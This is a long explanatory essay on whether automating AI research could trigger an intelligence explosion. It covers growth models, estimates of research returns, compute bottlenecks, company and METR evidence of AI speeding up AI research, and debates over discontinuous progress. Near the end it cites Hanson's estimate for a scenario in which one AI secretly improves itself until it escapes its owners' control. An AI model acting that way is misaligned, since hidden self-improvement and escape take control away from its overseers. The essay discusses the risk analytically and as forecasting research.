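Progress never stops, even in the bottom row. Capability there grows roughly as the fifth power of time, so "dying out" means that the acceleration fails, which *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* calls a software fizzle. The three rows look similar at first. After two years the top row is only about six weeks ahead of the middle one, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide.

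This model describes a growing number of AI workers, each no more intelligent than the first. Ord therefore calls it a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the workers could also look for ways to make AI more intelligent. But he says even unlimited efficiency might not produce AI that outperforms people at everything, since performance could level off on tasks where no computer can check the answers.

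The power law is an assumption. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, considers a case in which the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, so growth is barely faster than linear. The author finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design because computer chess shows them, although the usual chess rating is itself a logarithmic scale. Ord considers a case of faster-than-exponential growth, $\dot{A} = A\log A$, which could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the research community grew. Capability would then grow doubly exponentially, with its number of digits doubling at regular intervals, but it would never reach infinity.

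### How long each round takes

These equations treat feedback as continuous, as if every improvement contributed to further research as soon as someone thought of it. In practice, developers have to test an idea, train a model with it and deploy that model before the idea can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that growth can't be singular unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

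In Chalmers's four-year series, successive doublings of chip speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on. This matches an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Each round doubles the speed, so the speed reaches infinity at four years only because the rounds get shorter.

Now suppose that no chip company can bring out a new generation in less than three months. The rounds then last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round also lasts 3 months. After four years the chips are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed multiplies by 16 every year after that. The minimum turns singular growth into exponential growth, though still far faster than any in the history of computing.

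Ord's general result sets two conditions for singular growth: the rounds must take a finite total time, and capability must grow without limit over them. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for missing the other. If the $n$th round takes $1/n$ years, growth is not singular, even if every round multiplies capability by two to the power of its current value, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no limit. If the $n$th round takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, the rounds add up to about a century, and growth is singular even if each round adds only $1/n$ to capability.

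In practice, generation times vary enormously. Ord estimates that an agent can revise the software scaffold around a fixed model in seconds, but that improving the main training run takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. In a sequence he considers plausible, growth starts exponentially at the human pace, then speeds up as AI takes over the research and shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues exponentially at a faster rate than at the start, then levels off near some ceiling.

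That sequence assumes that each round raises capability by a constant proportion. Li and colleagues also model a fixed deployment delay, but they let a larger AI workforce achieve more in each round. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents singular growth. With a three-month delay and a $\lambda/\beta$ ratio of 1.386, though, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months, so growth is still faster than exponential. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether a million AI researchers could achieve much more than a thousand while waiting for the same training run.

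People could also lengthen the rounds on purpose by requiring approvals. In Luuk's simulations of purely digital work, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as a regular one. When a tenth of the steps also needed slow authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because its greater intelligence didn't speed up the approvals.

Some warning signs are therefore ambiguous. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would be faster than exponential but need not be singular. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth unless researchers assume a particular form for the growth equation. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

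### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can measure $\lambda$ and $\beta$ in a fully automated loop, because none exists yet. Researchers estimate them from periods when people did the work, and the simplest method gives only their ratio. If progress continues at a steady percentage rate, growth in research effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of the problems. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is then the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort.

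Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the source of Thorstad's eighteenfold figure for computer chips, measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, a ratio of about 5. Thorstad cites this history against an intelligence explosion, but the ratio is well above the threshold for one. The calculation overstates the returns to chip research because it ignores the rising cost of factories. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated a $\beta$ of about 3 with $\lambda$ set to 1, and a feedback loop with those returns would die out.

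AI research could resemble either case, so estimates from software are more useful. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) tried several statistical methods. For the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep good records of their tests, the estimated ratio was about 0.8, below the threshold of 1. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, similar estimates leave a substantial chance that the ratio is above 1, but their uncertainty ranges also include values below it. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster, which would put the ratio above 1.

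In September 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues published the working paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they urged governments to act. Li and colleagues give the paper's central estimates as $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. Because $\beta$ is so close to 1, the two meanings of "r" have nearly the same value here, about 1.39. The working paper also cites an estimate of the ratio with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, a range that includes both self-improvement that clearly dies out and a very fast explosion.

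A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the research workforce more than doubles the speed of progress. Duplicated work would have the opposite effect, and Ord's statement of Jones's model limits $\lambda$ to at most 1. AI research may benefit from scale in this way, or some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from their growing supply of chips. If $\lambda$ were 1 and $\beta$ stayed at 1.01, the loop would fall just short of the threshold, though re-estimating the model with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 would probably change $\beta$ too.

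To calculate what this uncertainty means for timing, Li and colleagues chose a spread of possible ratios to match the 90% interval and assumed that capability was initially doubling about every 4.5 months. This gave a 74% chance of a ratio above 1. Among those cases, the median time to the singularity was 17 months, but 15% took more than five years and 7% took more than ten. They stress that these figures illustrate the mathematics and aren't forecasts. The figures are useful mainly for showing that growth could be certain to become singular and still take decades to do so, if the ratio is only slightly above 1.

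In the same model, companies could prevent singular growth by moving AI workers from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety research. Moving a fixed share would only delay the explosion, so the share would have to grow with capability. At the working paper's central values, moving 47% of the workers once AI was ten times as capable as today, and 85% once it was a thousand times as capable, would make growth exponential. Li and colleagues give an example in which oversight still falls further and further behind.

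Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think all these numbers rest on weaker data than most people realise. Counting papers in a field misses ideas that came from other fields, and counting one company's staff and chips misses research done elsewhere. To measure output, researchers often have only an average rate of improvement over many years. Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of the same history. That seems right, because the historical estimates fall on both sides of the threshold and most are close enough that modest errors could move them across it.

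Most of these estimates treat software as a closed loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research that improve one another, so that better AI software can speed up other technologies and benefit from them in turn. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. Software research could therefore contribute to an explosion even if it fell short of the threshold by itself. If Ord is right about generation times, the six-year date is better read as the point when growth would become extremely fast rather than infinite.

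### Whether compute is a bottleneck

AI researchers would need to test their ideas, and in machine learning that usually means training models. A company can copy its software researchers as soon as it has chips to run them on, but copying them doesn't create more chips for experiments. Economists often describe such a situation by combining labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$ into a single research input:

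$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The number $\rho$ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is positive, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and $F$ can grow without limit while $K$ stays fixed. If it is negative, the amount of compute limits how large $F$ can get. For $\rho = -0.2$, if both inputs start at 1 and labour then grows without limit, $F$ never exceeds $2^{5}$, or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly reports that at this value, an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30.

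A commenter on that post objected that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research had already changed by orders of magnitude. The formula predicts that one of them should have become a hard limit by then, but neither had. The post's author found the objection compelling and raised the estimate of $\rho$, but thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, rather than compute in general. That number may have changed much less, because the largest models have been growing too.

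Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) found that whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how compute is measured. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily research compute and labour replace each other. When they measured compute as a total amount, the estimates showed that the two inputs were substitutes, so a shortage wouldn't stop an explosion. When they adjusted compute for the size of the leading models, the same data showed that the inputs were complements and compute was a bottleneck.

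The adjusted version seems closer to how AI research works, at least for the largest gains. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes University of Chicago research that found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds in general, AI researchers who can run only small experiments will tend to miss the most valuable discoveries.

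Eth and Davidson reply that the amount of compute an experiment needs isn't fixed. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a company with a constant supply of chips could run more of them each year. This weakens the bottleneck as long as companies use the freed compute to run more experiments, but in the past they have also used it to train bigger models. A company that wanted to maximise the speed of self-improvement might use more of it for experiments.

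More workers may also get in each other's way. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and compute to a problem will lead to more repetition and wasted work. In Jones's equation, that means a $\lambda$ well below 1. The loop dies out if $\lambda$ is even slightly below $\beta$, so this wasted work could matter as much as a shortage of chips.

An explosion would also eventually reach limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that after AI can fully automate AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching effective limits. Developers have recently been multiplying the effective compute for training by about ten each year, so this equals between 6 and 16 years of progress at the recent rate. These limits are guesses, but they suggest that an explosion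 could be very dramatic and still be finite.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology, but he denies that this will become a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

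The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, summarises its main arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). Naam argues that, in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of the research process. He also argues that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and faster progress will require exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

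Self-improvement could speed up even if each improvement takes more work than the last because, as Thorstad's critics replied, the supply of AI labour may grow faster than the work required. Naam's point about compute is a more serious objection. AI companies improved their software while buying far more chips every year, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better ideas may have come from running more experiments. A software explosion on a fixed supply of chips would not have additional chips for experiments.

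Newer evidence on acceleration counts against his view. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and they still consider an explosion unlikely. In a November study, METR attributes most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

Even if progress had looked steady, that would have been weak evidence against an explosion. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every new idea as it arrives and knows both the normal rate of ideas and exactly how that rate would rise in an explosion. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine ideas to distinguish acceleration from steady progress with a 5% chance of error. On average, the ninth arrives 17.3 months into an explosion that should last 19. If each idea improves capability by only 1%, the observer needs 130 of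 them, but they come so quickly that the observer can tell after 6.6 months, with about ten months of the explosion left. Real observers know much less, so they would probably notice later.

The best reply to Naam is that a loop in which people still do many of the steps is a poor guide to one in which they do none. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here, because the steps people still do limit the speed of the whole loop, and automating the last of them removes that limit. Measurements could therefore show a weak loop until shortly before full automation. This reply doesn't show that the automated loop would run away, which would still depend on $\lambda$, $\beta$ and compute.

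The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects the remaining steps to fall quickly. AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, suits AI because much of the work consists of persistently trying combinations of known ideas, and researchers can check whether a result is better. He adds that AI systems already work at about ten times human speed.

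The comparison with mathematics works well for small research tasks, where a system can try thousands of ideas and get a score for each. It is weaker for ideas that help only in the largest models, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while checking a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. If Josephson's result holds, the ideas that take the most computation to test are also the ones that matter most, so although Patel's argument makes full automation of the thinking more likely, progress would still have to wait for experiments.

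## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

During 2026, leading AI companies released figures on how much their models help build the next ones. The reported speedups range from less than twofold to twelvefold, largely because they measure different things. AI can write a large share of a company's code, make coding faster, make research as a whole faster, or make the models themselves improve faster. The last matters most for an intelligence explosion and is the hardest to measure.

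### From code to capability

Suppose AI writes 90% of a researcher's code, but the researcher still has to explain each task and check the result, so coding takes a fifth of the time it used to. If coding filled 40% of the working week, and choosing and interpreting experiments filled the rest, a week's work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 weeks, so the researcher works about 1.47 times as fast.

Research also needs chips for experiments, and faster coding doesn't supply any. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers find better methods only √1.47, or about 1.21, times as fast. Better methods are in turn only one source of progress, because companies also train on more compute each year. If a share $s$ of normal progress comes from methods, and researchers work $u$ times as fast, capability improves faster by a factor of

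$$g = (1-s) + s\sqrt{u}.$$

If $s$ is one half, $g$ is about 1.1, so models in this example improve only about 10% faster even though AI writes nine-tenths of the code.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, does this kind of calculation in reverse. She estimates that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, methods must be improving two to three times as fast and researchers working four to nine times as fast. She then raises the figure for researchers to perhaps tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

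Her answer depends on how well labour can replace compute. In the formula, with $s$ at one half, labour must speed up ninefold to double the pace. If labour and compute replace each other less easily, with the $\rho$ of −0.2 that some economists consider, labour must speed up about twelvefold.

### Code, tasks and coding speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes more than 80% of that code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports. When code is easier to write, people also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, much of it less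 valuable.

The count is still somewhat informative. In a July essay for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code means that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. One assumption that gives roughly this result is that output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, so that eight times as much code doubles output.

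Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a task without a person having to correct it. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the success rate on substantial tasks rose from under 40% in September 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and on open-ended problems from under 20% to 76%. In one case, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days.

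These rates come closer to measuring automation than the code share does, but another copy of Claude judges whether each attempt succeeded, and it may miss the mistakes that the first copy missed. The mix of tasks may also have changed as staff learned what to hand over. The trend shows that AI needs less help with the work it is given, but not how much this speeds up the development of the next model.

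Staff estimates of their own speedup are higher and less reliable. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that the Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. A LessWrong post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, disputes this and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

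Experiments can avoid that problem. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on experienced software developers' tasks, and found that the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). This kind of experiment measures only the speed of coding, and the 2025 result is for much weaker tools than today's. METR tried to update it, but a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour affected who took part, and METR couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once (METR 2026). METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

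### Choosing experiments

If compute is scarce, a researcher who picks better experiments is worth more than one who codes faster. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent always runs them, so a model gets no credit for coding well. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. *TasteVal* compares the model's result on each problem with the best attempt by an expert. It uses 24 recruited experts, with at least two on each problem.

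Experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. On this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

The final scores, however, continued to double every 14.6 months, with no break in the trend. The two results are compatible because scores usually rise quickly at first and then flatten, so a model that does slightly better throughout can pass the experts' final score much earlier without ending far above it. Whether the acceleration matters therefore depends on whether AI companies mainly need to reach known levels of performance cheaply or to reach new ones.

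TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, and choosing one may be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among the researchers themselves was 77%. A model that designs experiments well but can't tell which questions are worth asking would speed up research directed by people more than research that runs without them.

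### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of how fast AI capabilities are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

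Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and also drew on evidence it could not publish. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before, which is about 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

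That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This is an example of Chalmers's rescaling problem, because stretching one part of the scale can sharpen a bend in the trend or nearly remove it. The tasks are also well specified, with answers that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

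METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If AI contributes 80% of the extra 14 points a year, it alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. With $s$ at one half in the formula above, that would require researchers to work about six times as fast.

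In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff reported an even larger speedup of their own work, averaging twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster progress, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

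Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. Cotra says the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they cover its analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration. This finding bears directly on the dispute over compute, but readers have to take it on trust.

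In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI below twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

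### Loop or one-time speedup?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI assistance. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025. The leading models aren't improving four times as fast as the original trend, as they should be if AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first. Anthropic may have received the same one-time boost as OpenAI, only later.

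This reading also fits METR's finding that the acceleration fell to 1.4-fold when the analysis included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. But the acceleration would also fall if OpenAI had sped up before the comparison began. METR answers that AI is now sustaining the faster pace, but this claim rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

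Anthropic may instead have made one large jump when it introduced Mythos, a family of larger models. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out because they keep improving at the faster rate. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump fits well if the later slope is also steeper, at 1.63 times the earlier one. Todd had argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain Mythos itself. A reasonable reading of both sources is that other causes produced the jump, and using the new model then produced a smaller speedup.

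A self-reinforcing loop should make the pace keep rising. METR mainly compares one steady rate before October 2025 with another after it, which can detect a change of pace but gives little evidence about whether the pace is still rising. Cotra argues that even a steady doubled pace implies growing help from AI, because ideas get harder to find while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. That follows if the supply of easy ideas stayed the same, but a new training method can add to it, and nostalgebraist thinks one did.

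AI research also still needs people. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Anthropic's researchers, however, described early signs that it soon might. The study is therefore evidence of a real and probably AI-driven speedup at one company, but it does not establish that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. It still led many forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner.

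### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's data concern pretraining, the earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. At a loss of 0.99, the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and at a loss of 0.76 that number falls to 2.1.

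*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

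That ratio is large partly because earlier progress was slow. The fitted line falls by only about 0.07 between 2022 and early 2026, less than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in early 2023. OpenAI's base models therefore seem to have barely improved on this measure for almost three years. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. On this view, the company applied its backlog of ideas and used chips it had been unable to exploit, which would produce one steep fall followed by a slower one.

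That is a better default explanation than a self-reinforcing loop, although AI may well have helped to clear the backlog. With a loop, the steep fall would continue after the backlog ran out, and less than a year of data is too little to show that.

It is also unclear how much the lower loss has improved capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Epoch Capabilities Index and a METR index show no break corresponding to the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. If so, a model could become much better at predicting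 one token while gaining less from a long chain of reasoning, though METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

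## Whether AI progress comes in jumps

A feedback loop could make AI progress very fast even if no single advance is large. Some people also expect a jump, in which one new system is far better than everything before it. This possibility matters for safety as well as forecasting, because people would have no chance to learn from slightly weaker systems first.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures jumps in years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would lead people to expect, and its size is how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity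 is 95 years. If a record rises by $\Delta$ over $t$ years, and the earlier rate was $r$ per year, the discontinuity is

$$D = \frac{\Delta}{r} - t.$$

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithm of the record. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, and large if it is at least 100 years. A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend.

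AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points before counting a jump as a discontinuity, since otherwise there is no past rate to compare it with. It also excludes first appearances. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would be infinitely many years of progress but is uninformative.

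Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend heavily on which curve the researcher fits to earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend in the size of British warships. If using AI to do AI research makes growth hyperbolic, a model that looks like a jump against an exponential trend could be on the hyperbolic one.

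### Smooth progress can be very fast

AI progress can be fast without coming in jumps. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast by Tom Davidson that doesn't require a jump at any step. In it, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Neither doubling has happened yet.

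A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, describes a case in which AI and people produce interchangeable goods, so total output is the sum of the two, and AI's output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the previous four years, AI's output had grown from almost nothing to match people's, so the economy had already doubled once and takeoff was slow. If AI's output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. With human output growing at 3% a year, the economy would have grown by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so takeoff would count as fast, even though AI's output grew at the same yearly rate throughout.

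Christiano's criterion therefore tests how fast AI's economic effects grow, and a fast result doesn't imply a jump in ability. The result also depends on adoption. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay near its old trend until a superintelligence takes over, because regulation and slow-moving companies would limit earlier AI's economic effect. Christiano isn't certain of a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and the comment raises an earlier estimate of 30% to between 40% and 50%.

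### Three reasons to expect a jump

The best-known argument for a jump compares humans with chimpanzees. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference in ability. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size were enough, humans would probably have appeared sooner. Natural selection, which has no foresight, turned an animal that used simple tools into one that builds spacecraft, and he sees no sign in the record of human ancestors that each improvement took much longer than the last.

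AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering. Humans may not have been far ahead of their ancestors at what it did select for, short-term survival and reproduction. Developers who aim directly at useful abilities should be able to build something humanlike but somewhat worse first. People may also owe much of their success to language, which lets them share inventions, and less to the power of individual brains. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a fairly small change in design that improved many abilities at once. This shows that such changes exist, but not that AI developers, who test for useful abilities at every stage, will come across one without passing through weaker versions.

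A second argument is that general intelligence may need several components, and a system missing one of them may be almost useless. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a description of a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Yudkowsky's usual analogy is a nuclear reactor. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the analogy concerns the change in a single pile of uranium from almost inert to highly reactive as workers add material, not the explosive power of nuclear weapons.

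Each splitting atom in the pile releases neutrons that split, on average, $k$ more. After 10,000 rounds, a thousand neutrons will almost certainly have died out if $k$ is 0.999, but will have become about 22 million if $k$ is 1.001. A tiny change in the pile therefore completely changes the outcome, much as a tiny change in $\lambda$ or $\beta$ does for AI research. But with $k$ at 1.001, doubling takes nearly 700 rounds, which is quick for neutrons because each round lasts a fraction of a second. If each round were a three-month training run, one doubling would take more than 170 years. For AI to behave like the reactor, $k$ would have to be well above 1 or the rounds very short, and Yudkowsky assumes both.

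He also predicted that a self-improving system would either get stuck without outside help or break through into an explosion, with few systems in between. Current AI does not settle this, because people are still involved in improving it. But AI that is moderately useful for AI research has existed for at least a year without an explosion, so there has been time to study a weaker form of self-improvement. *AGI is not a milestone* rejects the nuclear analogy altogether, arguing that no particular capability threshold matters and that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world. The claim about impact is plausible for most of the economy, where adoption is slow, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is trained.

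In his third argument, Yudkowsky expects a better method to bring large gains from chips that already exist or that a developer can rent at short notice. If a human-level method arrived when chips were plentiful, a developer could run many copies at once, or a much larger version. AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using as much as they could. Other software can be copied too. A company can install a new audio player on millions of machines, but the new player replaces a slightly worse one that was already there.

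The reply about hardware looks stronger now than when AI Impacts made it, because AI companies buy as many chips as they can and use them heavily. A better method could still make those chips more effective, but effective training compute is growing about tenfold a year, so even a hundredfold improvement would equal only about two years of progress.

### Hanson and Christiano on gradual progress

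The economist Robin Hanson thinks large jumps are rare because innovation consists mostly of small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that research on innovation supports this, and that no academic field depends on a few huge advances when progress is measured by citations. A system made of many parts, improved by many teams, would therefore improve gradually even if some parts improved suddenly. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson gives well under a 1% chance to a scenario in which one AI secretly improves itself until it escapes its owners' control. He argues that very large advances, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that stay secret for long are each rare, so all three together are rarer still. If the three tend to occur together, though, the combination is less rare than this argument suggests.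 For example, a company that made a huge, general advance would have more reason than usual to keep it secret.

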